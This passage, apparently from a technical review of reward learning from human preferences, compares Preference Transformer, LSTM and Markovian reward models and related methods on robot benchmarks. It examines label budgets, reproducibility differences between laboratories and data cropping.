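With 200 human labels, search-based weighting reached 56.4% on box-close and 70.0% on a sweeping task, compared with 19.2% and 39.2% for PT. PT had no demonstration to learn from, so the difference reflects the demonstration as well as the method.

Gao and colleagues also compared the distribution of learned rewards with that of the true rewards on one task. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was 0.48 with their weights and 4.46 with equal weights. This is weak evidence about credit, because shuffling the rewards among the steps would not change either number. Their reward curves for box-close and a dial-turning task are more relevant and follow the true reward closely.

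The method gives more weight to steps that resemble a successful demonstration, so it tends to underweight mistakes, which can also decide a preference. If a judge rejects a segment because the robot drops the lid, the drop may be the decisive step, but it probably looks nothing like the demonstration and so gets little weight.

### State importance from a world model

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* takes its additional information from a world model, a transformer that learns to predict the next state. The method, Hindsight PRIOR, rests on the idea that people attend to the states that best summarise what happened, and that these are also the states that help most in predicting what comes next. It averages the attention that each step receives across the transformer's layers to get an importance share α_t. Each step then gets a target equal to its share of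 the segment's predicted total:

$$\text{target}_t = \alpha_t \sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat r_k$$

For rewards of 1, 2 and −1 and shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the total is 2, and multiplying it by each share gives targets of 0.4, 1.4 and 0.2. A squared error pulls the rewards towards these targets, while the usual preference loss fits the labels. All the targets in a segment have the same sign, so a good step in a bad segment can get a negative target. The model also cannot learn anything from the squared error alone, since a reward of zero everywhere makes that error zero. This fits the finding that agents learned nothing when the squared error dominated training.

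The experiments added this loss to PEBBLE, a method that collects labels while the agent learns. With scripted labels and a Markovian reward model, the normalised success rate on MetaWorld rose from 0.56 to 0.66, and the normalised return on a set of locomotion tasks rose from 0.48 to 0.59. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% wrong labels did better than PEBBLE with no wrong labels. Giving every step an equal share of the total did about as well as plain PEBBLE, so the gain came from the importance estimates and not from spreading out the total. Because the scripted labels come from summing the benchmark's reward, without attention to particular steps, they cannot test whether the steps a world model marks as important also matter to a human judge.

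Gao and colleagues tried their own demonstration weights in this kind of squared-error loss. With 200 labels, success rates on three tasks were 36.8%, 32.8% and 38.4%, compared with 74.8%, 59.0% and 48.4% when the same weights were applied directly to the segment score. They suspect that the additional loss conflicts with the preference loss.

An earlier version of Hindsight PRIOR shows that a constant the labels leave undetermined can affect the agent's behaviour. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, used an 8×8 grid in which the agent should reach a corner quickly and every step should have a negative reward. From 40 comparisons, PEBBLE correctly learned lower rewards further from the goal, but made them all positive, so an agent could gain by never arriving. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, PEBBLE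 also produced the best policy. They also used a separate network, which the later method dropped, that took both segments in a pair as input to find the steps that decided the label. A segment may win only because the other one went badly, and then none of its own steps deserves much credit.

### Attention and episode returns

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* describes ARES, which trains a transformer to predict numerical episode returns instead of preference labels. ARES then sets the final row of the trained network's attention to zero everywhere except at step t, and uses the resulting output as the reward for that step. It stores these rewards in a table, and as the agent trains, it receives the reward stored for the most similar state and action.

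ARES was tested in 13 combinations of environment and learning algorithm where the agent would otherwise see only the return at the end. With data from an agent that was still learning, the results were strong in ten combinations and often close to those with the true step rewards. With small sets of random behaviour, ARES did better than the delayed reward in seven, matched it in four and did worse in two. It did poorly on HalfCheetah, a running robot, even with data from the learning agent.

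These results do not show that attention recovers the true credit, and the paper gives no theoretical guarantee of the step rewards' quality. The lookup also does not use history, so in the Key task it could not distinguish a treasure step with the key from one without it. A remark in the appendix does favour attention over recurrence, though the paper gives no figures for the comparison. In a grid task with a large final bonus, LSTM-based methods tended to give a positive reward to some state before the goal, and the agent then kept returning to that state indefinitely.

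*AttnSR* (2026) uses attention in a similar way for language-model agents, but takes it from the policy itself. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 91.2% to 97.1%. It reached only 92.3% with rewards that increased towards the end of the episode, so the placement of the rewards mattered. The paper treats attention as a heuristic, not as evidence of what caused the outcome, and warns that the added rewards may change which policy is best.

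## Direct comparisons on human and scripted labels

Because preference labels don't fully determine the reward at each step, researchers usually judge a reward model by the policies that agents learn from it. Kim and colleagues made the main direct comparison of a Markovian network, the LSTM baseline and PT. They trained all three on the same labels, which they provided themselves, using 100 to 1,000 per dataset. They then trained a policy on each learned reward using implicit Q-learning with its original settings. They repeated the whole procedure eight times with different random seeds and tested each policy over 100 episodes in AntMaze, 50 in Robosuite and 10 in the locomotion tasks.

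The dataset names describe how the behaviour was generated. In AntMaze, "play" data come from robots heading for hand-picked goals, and "diverse" data come from robots with random starts and goals. For Hopper and Walker2d, "medium-replay" is the stored experience of a partly trained agent, and "medium-expert" combines equal amounts of behaviour from a partly trained agent and an expert. The last column gives the same algorithm's results with the benchmark's own reward.

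| Dataset | Markovian | LSTM | PT | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, play | 31.13 | 62.88 | 70.13 | 73.88 |
| AntMaze medium, diverse | 19.38 | 20.13 | 65.25 | 68.13 |
| AntMaze large, play | 24.25 | 14.13 | 42.38 | 48.75 |
| AntMaze large, diverse | 5.88 | 0.00 | 19.63 | 44.38 |
| **AntMaze average** | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.56 | 57.88 | 84.54 | 83.06 |
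| Hopper medium-expert | 57.75 | 38.63 | 68.96 | 73.55 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 72.07 | 77.00 | 71.27 | 73.11 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.32 | 110.39 | 110.13 | 107.75 |
| **Locomotion average** | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 84.75 | 91.50 | 91.75 | 96.75 |
| Lift, six mixed operators | 91.00 | 90.75 | 86.75 | 86.75 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 68.00 | 62.00 | 69.67 | 74.50 |
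| Can, six mixed operators | 47.50 | 30.50 | 50.50 | 56.25 |
| **Robosuite average** | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

PT beat the LSTM on nine of the twelve datasets, and the evidence is strongest on AntMaze. On the medium maze with diverse data, for example, PT led by 45 points, with a standard error of about 6.

The locomotion result is much less certain. All of PT's lead there comes from Hopper, where results varied so much between runs that the gap on both datasets is less than two standard errors. On Hopper medium-replay, the LSTM averaged 57.88 with a standard deviation of 40.63. The LSTM did slightly better than PT on both Walker2d datasets. It also did better on lifting with mixed operators, but PT was 20 points ahead on moving cans with mixed operators.

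The LSTM was not clearly better than the Markovian network either. Its AntMaze average was higher only because of its result on the medium maze with play data. On the other three AntMaze datasets it averaged 11.4, against the Markovian network's 16.5. Its locomotion lead similarly depends on Hopper medium-replay, and it came last on Robosuite. Letting the reward depend on history was evidently not enough to produce better policies.

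All eight runs on a dataset used the same labelled pairs, so the standard deviations reflect chance in training but not in which pairs the authors labelled.

### Scripted labels, human ratings and a policy with history

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher total benchmark reward.

| Tasks | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | PT |
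|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| Robosuite | Human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |
| Robosuite | Scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |

With scripted labels, the LSTM had the best locomotion average because of a single dataset, Hopper medium-expert. The LSTM scored 85.97 there and PT scored 39.14, again with very large differences between runs. PT scored higher than the LSTM on both medium-replay datasets.

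PT's average scores were similar with scripted and human labels, while the other two models did worse with human labels in all three groups of tasks. The largest drop within AntMaze was in the medium maze with diverse data, where the LSTM scored 67.00 with scripted labels and 20.13 with human ones, compared with 68.13 and 65.25 for PT. Kim and colleagues conclude that people take account of context and decisive moments that the simpler models miss. But equal weights do not restrict which labels a history-dependent model can fit, so the LSTM's drop may instead be due to difficulty in learning a good solution or greater sensitivity to inconsistent labels.

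The scripted results also raise doubts about the Markovian baseline. In the medium maze with diverse data, it scored only 4.25 with scripted labels, even though a Markovian reward produced those labels. The network's inability to use history therefore cannot explain the failure, which may be due to the small number of labels or the way the network was trained. The LSTM and PT also have exactly the same scripted score and standard deviation for the medium maze with play data (66.13 ± 3.36), which looks like a copying error.

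Neither kind of label gives an ideal test. Kim and colleagues found that the scripted teacher's labels often differed from their own. In one AntMaze pair, it preferred a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, and in a Walker2d pair it did not account for a fall. But the scores in all these tables use the benchmark's reward, which the scripted teacher also uses to choose its labels. A reward model could therefore score lower because it learned the human judgements perfectly.

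To address this, they also compared the trained agents directly. In 40 trials on the AntMaze tasks, an evaluator, again one of the authors, watched two trajectories from agents trained with different rewards, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. Evaluators skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. They preferred PT's agents to those of both other models. This supports PT's advantage in AntMaze by the authors' standards, but the test did not cover the locomotion tasks, where the LSTM came closer to PT.

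When the policy received the reward predicted for the previous step as a small piece of history, PT outperformed the LSTM on all eight datasets. PT's average fell from 49.35 to 37.79 on AntMaze and from 83.72 to 76.91 on locomotion. The LSTM's average fell far more on locomotion, which doubled the gap there to 25 points.

### A second comparison with 100 labels per dataset

Zhao and colleagues included the LSTM baseline and PT in their tests of PrefMMT, the transformer that encodes states and actions separately. They took human labels for AntMaze and locomotion from Kim and colleagues, collected new ones for four MetaWorld tasks, and used 100 labels per dataset. Each average covers four datasets and five runs.

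| Tasks | Markovian | LSTM | PT | PrefMMT | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 17.30 | 9.42 | 41.08 | 56.42 | 48.78 |
| Locomotion | 69.47 | 66.88 | 83.00 | 88.26 | 75.95 |
| MetaWorld | 63.29 | 62.44 | 62.34 | 73.11 | 62.55 |

PT beat the LSTM on all eight AntMaze and locomotion datasets, including the two Walker2d datasets where PT had narrowly lost in the first experiment. This time the LSTM scored below the Markovian network in all three groups.

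On MetaWorld, the averages of the three older models were within one point of each other, and the LSTM was slightly ahead of PT on two of the four tasks, sweeping an object into a hole and pressing a button. History may matter little for these tasks. However, PrefMMT scored about ten points higher than the rest, so the tasks were hard enough to separate good reward models from bad ones.

PrefMMT also did better than the benchmark's own reward in all three groups. This is plausible in AntMaze because a learned reward can guide the robot long before it gets near the goal.

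PrefMMT had the best score on eight of the twelve datasets. PT beat it on three of the others, and the Markovian network beat it on closing a window. For these four datasets, Zhao and colleagues compared human labels on 50 new pairs with the predictions of PrefMMT and of the model that had beaten it. PrefMMT's predictions correlated more closely with the human labels on all four, so a reward model can predict people's choices better and still produce a weaker policy. This test measured the reward models directly but did not include the LSTM.

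### Network or weights

PT's lead over the LSTM could come from its network or from its scoring rule. Zhao and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of PrefMMT that help distinguish these explanations. PrefIntra keeps the separate causal transformers for states and actions and averages their outputs into a reward. PrefInter keeps only the joint encoder, in which states and actions attend to each other. Both sum their rewards with equal weights, as the LSTM does. The table arranges the results by reward type and scoring rule, with the AntMaze average first and the locomotion average second.

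| | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian network | 17.30 / 69.47 | Not tested |
| LSTM | 9.42 / 66.88 | Not tested |
| Transformer | PrefIntra: 37.81 / 71.34; PrefInter: 37.88 / 78.44; PrefMMT: 56.42 / 88.26 | PT: 41.08 / 83.00 |

Replacing the LSTM with PrefIntra changes almost nothing except the network. On AntMaze, this raises the average by 28.4 points, about 90% of the difference between the LSTM and PT, which suggests that the transformer, rather than the importance weights, produced most of PT's advantage there. On locomotion, the gain is only 4.5 points, about a quarter of the difference between the LSTM and PT, and about one and a half times its standard error. On MetaWorld, the averages are nearly equal, at 62.54 and 62.44.

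Besides its scoring rule, PrefIntra differs from PT in having more layers and in never letting states and actions attend to each other, so the rest of the gap does not measure the value of the weights. PrefInter, which lets states and actions interact, is within five points of PT on locomotion. The full PrefMMT has no weight layer and beats PT in all three groups of tasks. Learned weights are therefore not necessary for a high score, though they might still improve a given network.

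Two simple experiments would settle more. The first is an LSTM with learned weights. PT's final layer needs only one vector per step, and the LSTM's hidden state could provide it:

$$\hat r_t = v^\top h_{t+1}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \operatorname{softmax}_t \langle W_q h_{i+1},\, W_k h_{t+1} \rangle$$

Here v, W_q and W_k are learned, and the softmax runs over the steps t. PT's advantage would be due to the scoring rule if this model matched PT, and to the network if it stayed near the LSTM baseline. The second experiment fixes every weight in PT at 1/H and changes nothing else. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report either experiment. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* combines attention-based importance estimates with a Markovian reward, so it does not substitute for either experiment.

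### The same LSTM with very different scores

The case for the network depends on the LSTM's low score in AntMaze, and that score differs between laboratories. Four datasets had 100 labels in both comparisons. The first number in each table cell comes from Kim and colleagues, and the second from Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | Markovian | LSTM | PT | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, play | 31.13 / 48.75 | 62.88 / 15.41 | 70.13 / 67.05 | 73.88 / 67.35 |
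| AntMaze medium, diverse | 19.38 / 10.70 | 20.13 / 15.55 | 65.25 / 62.40 | 68.13 / 60.00 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 57.75 / 76.91 | 38.63 / 59.41 | 68.96 / 83.77 | 73.55 / 69.20 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.32 / 99.77 | 110.39 / 93.96 | 110.13 / 103.52 | 107.75 / 103.31 |

In the medium maze with play data, the LSTM's score dropped by 47 points, while PT's dropped by 3 and the Markovian network's rose by 18. The LSTM's drop is probably due to differences in how each group built or trained it, but Zhao and colleagues refer readers to a project website for those details. The labels are unlikely to be the reason, since Zhao and colleagues used the ones Kim and colleagues had collected. Differences in policy training seem too small to explain the drop, as the score with the benchmark's own reward fell by only 6.5 points. Chance doesn't explain it either, because the standard deviation across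 runs was about 6 in the first experiment and 5 in the second.

On the disputed dataset, PrefIntra scored 61.55, slightly below the LSTM's 62.88 in the first experiment. If Zhao and colleagues' LSTM had also reached 62.88, PrefIntra's average lead on AntMaze would shrink from 28.4 to 16.5 points. The transformer would still lead, mainly because of the other medium maze.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the LSTM's weak results to its limited ability to capture long-range dependencies. That explanation does not fit the first experiment well, because an LSTM with the same basic design reached 90% of PT's score there in the same maze with the same number of labels.

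### A better-tuned Markovian model

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained a Markovian reward model on Kim and colleagues' human labels for locomotion and Robosuite. They kept the same policy algorithm and settings but tuned the reward model carefully. They also augmented the data by training on random shorter stretches of the segments, such as 64 steps out of 100, with the original label. They averaged their results over five runs.

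| Dataset | Original Markovian model | Retuned Markovian model | PT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.56 | 70.20 | 84.54 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 57.75 | 103.0 | 68.96 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 72.07 | 68.79 | 71.27 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.32 | 109.1 | 110.13 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 84.75 | 98.84 | 91.75 |
| Lift, six mixed operators | 91.00 | 90.04 | 86.75 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 68.00 | 76.40 | 69.67 |
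| Can, six mixed operators | 47.50 | 53.6 | 50.50 |
| **Average** | 67.6 | 83.7 | 79.2 |

The retuned model beat PT's published score on five datasets, came within three points on the two Walker2d datasets, and was clearly behind only on Hopper medium-replay. Its average was 16 points higher than the original Markovian model's, compared with PT's gain of 12 points. The LSTM's published average on these datasets is 69.8. On this evidence, neither history nor attention is needed to explain PT's advantage over the original baseline outside AntMaze.

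Hejna and Sadigh credit both the tuning and the augmentation, but they did not separate the two effects for this model. For their main method, inverse preference learning, removing the augmentation lowered scores by between 1.4 and 4.4 points on four datasets. If augmentation had a similar effect on the Markovian model, tuning must explain most of the 59-point rise on Hopper medium-replay. On a separate manipulation task, changing only the number of reward training steps made a visible difference, with both too few and too many leading to worse policies.

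The comparison still favours the Markovian model in one respect, because PT and the LSTM did not get the same retuning. Hejna and Sadigh consider the augmentation inapplicable to history-dependent models. Cutting off the start of a segment would indeed hide events that a later reward may depend on, but researchers could still tune the learning rate or training length for an LSTM.

Inverse preference learning reached similar scores without a reward network. It trains the Q-function, the estimate of future reward, directly on the labels. Any Q-function implies a reward for each step:

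$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The method puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a network's output. The implied reward is Markovian and all steps count equally, yet the resulting policies did better than PT's published ones on five of the eight datasets. Hejna and Sadigh did not test AntMaze, the domain where PT's lead was largest.

### Later tests with crowdsourced labels

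*Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a platform and a benchmark with labels from about 100 paid workers who had no background in robotics. The workers saw five examples labelled by experts, and the researchers discarded labels from workers whose accuracy fell below a set threshold. The benchmark compares a Markovian model with a transformer adapted from Preference Transformer's public code over three runs, but it does not include an LSTM.

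With implicit Q-learning, the two models had almost the same average over six AntMaze datasets, 55.94 for the Markovian model and 56.12 for the transformer. On the four mazes that Kim and colleagues had used, the Markovian model averaged 51.7 and the transformer 51.1. The transformer's average had hardly changed from the 49.35 in Kim and colleagues' experiment, while the Markovian model's had risen more than 30 points from 20.16.

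Several differences could have helped the Markovian model. It used an ensemble of three networks, each with three layers and outputs limited to between −1 and 1, while the original baseline used a single two-layer network with unlimited outputs. It also learned from more labels than the 100 that Kim and colleagues collected for each medium maze. In the large mazes, where they collected 1,000, the original Markovian model still scored only 24.25 and 5.88.

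How the two reward models compare depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. *Uni-RLHF* also tested conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the dataset, and TD3BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The scores below use the crowdsourced labels, with the Markovian model first and the transformer second.

| Policy algorithm | AntMaze, six datasets | Locomotion, nine datasets |
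|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 55.94 / 56.12 | 73.29 / 69.09 |
| CQL | 37.06 / 50.14 | 50.14 / 55.65 |
| TD3BC | 23.75 / 25.43 | 51.86 / 71.76 |

The transformer led clearly on AntMaze with CQL and on locomotion with TD3BC. The paper suggests that the transformer captures key events in a way closer to human judgement. But the labels were the same in every row, so the transformer's rewards may instead be easier for a less stable algorithm to use. On locomotion, both algorithms scored above 76 with the benchmark's own reward, which means that much of the drop in score came from combining learned rewards with policy training.

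PT's code did not always reproduce its original results either. In a rerun on Hopper medium-replay with implicit Q-learning, the transformer scored 22.65, compared with 84.54 originally. The Markovian model in the same rerun scored 87.1.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Yuan and colleagues compared PrefMoE, which blends the rewards of several PrefMMT-style experts, with PrefMMT and a Markovian model, but not with PT or an LSTM. They used the crowdsourced labels from *Uni-RLHF* and the same policy algorithm.

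| Tasks | Markovian | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, six datasets | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze, two datasets | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| MetaWorld, five tasks | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

These results confirm PrefMMT's lead over a Markovian model, but the baseline is again weak. In the large maze with play data, the Markovian model scored 6.4, whereas the one in *Uni-RLHF* scored 49.86 with labels from the same source. On Hopper medium-replay, it scored 27.5, compared with 87.1 in *Uni-RLHF*.

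Yuan and colleagues describe the near-zero AntMaze result as a structural limitation of Markovian rewards that better labels could not remove. The earlier score contradicts this, and is also higher than PrefMMT's 36.8 and PrefMoE's 44.8 in the same maze.

Their tests with added label noise show how much the ranking can depend on label quality. They randomly reversed a growing share of the locomotion labels and included RIME-offline, a Markovian ensemble that filters out suspicious labels. Each additional 10% of reversed labels lowered PrefMMT's score by about 6.8 points, PrefMoE's by about 3.4 and RIME-offline's by about 2.5. With 30% reversed, RIME-offline scored 59.8 and PrefMMT 57.0, although RIME-offline had been about ten points behind without the added noise.

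The choice of benchmark may also hide differences between reward models. On Walker2d medium-expert, all three models in Kim and colleagues' experiment scored between 108 and 111, so this dataset gives almost no evidence about which reward was best. Yang and colleagues moved their main tests away from D4RL because of its "survival instinct issue", meaning that agents can do well there even with wrong rewards. They used 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, with data from agents that explored without a goal. They compared their method with five other preference-based methods on these tasks, but not with PT or an LSTM reward model.

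## How many labels each architecture needs

Researchers who compared the LSTM baseline with PT gave both models the same labels and checked which one led to the better policy. Someone planning a labelling budget has a different question: how many labels does each model need before its policy is good enough? Let S_A(n) be the average policy score that architecture A reaches with n labels. The number of labels it needs for a target score q is

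$$n_A(q) = \min\{\, n : S_A(n) \ge q \,\}$$

A comparison at a single budget measures S_A and S_B at one value of n, whereas finding n_A(q) takes scores at several values.

How many labels a lead in success rate saves depends on how quickly success rises as labels are added. Hejna and Sadigh trained a Markovian reward model on scripted labels for a drawer-opening task. The success rate was 65.9% with 500 labels, 87.2% with 1,000, 89.7% with 2,000 and 94.6% with 4,000. A rival model that needed half as many labels to reach the same success rates would lead by 21 points at 500 labels (87.2% against 65.9%) but by only 2.5 points at 1,000 (89.7% against 87.2%).

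### The budgets in use

Kim and colleagues argue that earlier methods need many labels because they assume Markovian rewards and weight every timestep equally, so they present PT partly as a way to reduce the number of labels needed. However, they trained every model on the same number of labels for each dataset and did not try smaller numbers.

| Datasets | Labels per dataset | Reported human time |
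|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| AntMaze, large | 1,000 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 500 | up to 10 minutes |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 100 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Robosuite, one skilled operator | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| Robosuite, six mixed operators | 500 | up to 10 minutes |

Some of these times look wrong. Judging 500 pairs in ten minutes leaves 1.2 seconds per pair, less than it takes to watch a single three-second clip, while judging 100 pairs in an hour or more leaves at least 36 seconds each. The times for the large mazes are more plausible, at 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per label, close to the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues measured. At five seconds each, 500 labels would take about 42 minutes.

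PT learned the double backflip from 300 labels, but Kim and colleagues give no results for fewer labels or for an LSTM. *Uni-RLHF* reports that a two-legged robot learned continuous front flips from 200 human labels, with settings taken from PEBBLE, whose reward model is Markovian. Continuous flips may not require the reward model to count rotations, so the lower number doesn't show that a Markovian model needs fewer labels than PT for the same task.

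### Large AntMaze with 1,000 labels and with 100

Zhao and colleagues used 100 labels for every dataset, including four for which Kim and colleagues had used 500 or 1,000. In each cell below, the first number comes from Kim and colleagues and the second from Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | PT | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, play | 1,000 / 100 | 24.25 / 8.10 | 14.13 / 6.71 | 42.38 / 18.20 | 48.75 / 35.55 |
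| AntMaze large, diverse | 1,000 / 100 | 5.88 / 1.66 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 19.63 / 16.65 | 44.38 / 32.20 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 500 / 100 | 11.56 / 29.73 | 57.88 / 51.12 | 84.54 / 69.24 | 83.06 / 58.25 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 500 / 100 | 72.07 / 71.47 | 77.00 / 63.02 | 71.27 / 75.48 | 73.11 / 73.03 |

In the large maze with play data, cutting the labels from 1,000 to 100 lowered PT's score by 57% and the LSTM's by 53%. PT with 100 labels beat the LSTM with 1,000, so PT may need less than a tenth as many labels as the LSTM.

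That conclusion is unsafe because policy training must have differed between the two laboratories. A policy trained on the benchmark's own reward uses no preference labels, yet its score in the same maze fell from 48.75 to 35.55 (last column). PT's score fell from 87% to 51% of the benchmark-reward score on the play data but rose from 44% to 52% on the diverse data. On Hopper medium-replay, the Markovian model gained 18 points with a fifth of the labels. In the medium maze with play data, where both groups used 100 labels, the two groups' LSTM scores differed by 47 points, more than any change in this table.

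### Learning curves for Markovian models

The drawer-opening results come from a learning-curve experiment on five MetaWorld tasks, but Hejna and Sadigh ran it only for a Markovian reward model and for inverse preference learning, which is also Markovian. They trained the policies only on the steps inside the labelled segments, so adding labels also gave the policies more behaviour to learn from. With 25 steps per segment, 500 pairs provide at most 25,000 steps, while 4,000 pairs provide up to 200,000. The curves therefore overstate what the labels alone contributed.

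A model's score also depends on which pairs happen to be chosen. On a plate-sliding task, the Markovian model scored 57.2% with 1,000 labels, 23.9% with 2,000 and 55.2% with 4,000. Hejna and Sadigh say such dips occur because some random sets of pairs are easier to learn from than others.

### Parameter counts and overfitting

A larger network might need more labels. Hejna and Sadigh list 2,942,218 parameters for PT, 508,746 for the LSTM baseline, 348,426 for the Markovian model and 278,537 for inverse preference learning. These totals include the policy and value networks. Inverse preference learning has no reward network, and the Markovian total exceeds its total by 69,889. That is exactly the size of a Hopper reward network with 14 inputs, two layers of 256 units and one output:

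$$15 \cdot 256 + 257 \cdot 256 + 257 = 69{,}889$$

Subtracting the shared 278,537 gives the size of each reward model.

| | Reported total | Reward model alone | Relative to Markovian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT | 2,942,218 | 2,663,681 | 38 |
| LSTM | 508,746 | 230,209 | 3.3 |
| Markovian | 348,426 | 69,889 | 1 |

PT's reward model is therefore almost 12 times as large as the LSTM's, although the reported totals differ only about sixfold. PT's figure is also higher than its published design suggests. One causal layer of width 256, with a feed-forward block of the usual fourfold width, has about 790,000 parameters, and the preference attention layer adds about 132,000. Position embeddings for 1,000 steps would bring the total to roughly 1.2 million, so Hejna and Sadigh may have counted the parameters of a larger version.

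A model's size alone is a poor guide to how many labels it needs. With 100 labels, even the Markovian network has about 700 parameters per label, so all three models can probably memorise their training sets. Hejna and Sadigh also tested much smaller networks, and the effect of reducing the size depended on the task. The table shows success rates for Markovian reward models by number of labels.

| Task | Units per layer | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
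|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 35 | 73.9 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 99.0 |
| Button press | 256 | 66.0 | 49.3 | 54.7 | 78.3 |
| Drawer opening | 35 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| Drawer opening | 256 | 65.9 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.6 |

On the button task, the small network did better with 500 labels than the large one with 2,000, but it hardly learned to open the drawer. Its policy and value networks were also smaller, so a weak policy may explain part of the failure.

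The length of training also matters. Hejna and Sadigh found that a Markovian model was easy to undertrain on Walker2d medium-replay, which has 500 labels, and to overtrain on Walker2d medium-expert, which has 100. Kim and colleagues trained PT for 10,000 steps in batches of 256, regardless of the number of labels. With 100 labels, this used each label at least 10,000 times, compared with about 1,600 times for the retuned Markovian model, which trained for 20,000 steps in batches of eight. PT still scored well with 100 labels despite this repetition, perhaps because of dropout and weight decay, but a shorter schedule might work better for it or the LSTM.

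Choosing the schedule properly also requires labels. Yuan and colleagues hold out 10% of their pairs and keep the version of the model that predicts these best. This gives 200 validation pairs from a set of 2,000 but only ten from a set of 100, and with ten pairs, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Cropping segments

Hejna and Sadigh's augmentation crops each segment to a random stretch to get more training examples from each label. A 64-step crop of a 100-step segment has 37 possible starting points, but the crops overlap so much that they provide far less information than 37 separately labelled segments.

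Without cropping, inverse preference learning lost an average of about 7 points on the four datasets with 100 labels and 3 points on the four with 500. Most of the 7-point average loss came from Hopper medium-expert, where the score fell from 74.5 to 51.3. Hejna and Sadigh also report that cropping made a large difference to the Markovian reward model on Hopper, so cropping may account for much of that model's improvement over the original baseline on Hopper.

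The Key task shows why Hejna and Sadigh consider cropping inapplicable to history-dependent models. Suppose a judge prefers a segment that visits the key and then the treasure to one that visits neither. If a crop removes the first half of both segments, the label trains the model to reward the treasure without the key, which contradicts the judge's other labels.

Cutting off the end of a segment does not have this effect, because the rewards of an LSTM or a causal transformer do not depend on later steps. The label may still be wrong for the shortened segment, which is also a problem for Markovian models. For example, if the judge rejected a segment because the robot fell at step 90, only 11 of the 37 crops include the fall.

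A history-dependent model could also use crops without losing any history. It would process the whole segment as usual and add up only the rewards inside the random stretch, which starts at step b:

$$S_{\text{crop}} = \sum_{t=b}^{b+63} \hat r_t(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$$

For PT, the importance weights inside the crop would have to be rescaled to add up to 1. This version saves no computation, but it should reduce the number of labels needed in the same way. It might even help history-dependent models more, because an LSTM can assign extra reward early and subtract it before step 100 without changing the full score, but a crop that ends in between, at step 80, would have a different score. Neither Hejna and Sadigh nor Kim and colleagues tried it.

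*Robometer* shows that a history-dependent transformer can learn from cropped behaviour in practice. During training, the model receives eight evenly spaced frames from a random segment of each video. Cropping may work for *Robometer*'s tasks because a single frame usually shows how far the robot has got.

### Which pairs, and whose judgements

Some pairs improve a model much more than others. *Uni-RLHF* compared ways of choosing 100 pairs for its ensemble of Markovian networks. One method started with 20 random pairs and then twice added the 40 pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On Hopper medium-replay, this method scored 63.28, compared with 42.75 for random pairs. With the full set of crowdsourced labels, which Yuan and colleagues put at 2,000 pairs, the same kind of model reached 87.1. The corresponding AntMaze test is unusable because two of its three results are identical to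 entries elsewhere in the paper, including the standard deviations, and one of those entries belongs to a different policy algorithm. Kim and colleagues suggest that PT's importance weights could also help choose informative pairs, but leave this to future work.

*Uni-RLHF* also includes a convolutional network for images, trained on 2,000 labels for each of five Atari games, but does not compare it with the Markovian network or the transformer on the same task. The table shows how much the source of the labels affects the average scores of those two with implicit Q-learning. Scores with scripted labels come first, followed by scores with crowdsourced labels. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated hand.

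| Tasks | Markovian | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 73.7 / 73.29 | 69.9 / 69.09 |
| AntMaze | 58.91 / 55.94 | 57.67 / 56.12 |
| Adroit | 53.46 / 49.33 | 55.39 / 54.08 |

Changing the labels reduced both models' performance only slightly. The Markovian model's larger drop on Adroit comes almost entirely from one hammering dataset, where its results varied widely between runs. However, worker training and label filtering brought agreement with experts to 98% on a driving task, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how the models perform with labels from careless judges.

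Wrong labels reduce the effective size of a dataset. If a random fraction ε of the labels is wrong, each label on a close pair carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one. Yuan and colleagues added up to 30% wrong labels in their noise test. At that rate the factor is 0.16, so 2,000 labels on close pairs carry about as much information as 320 clean ones.

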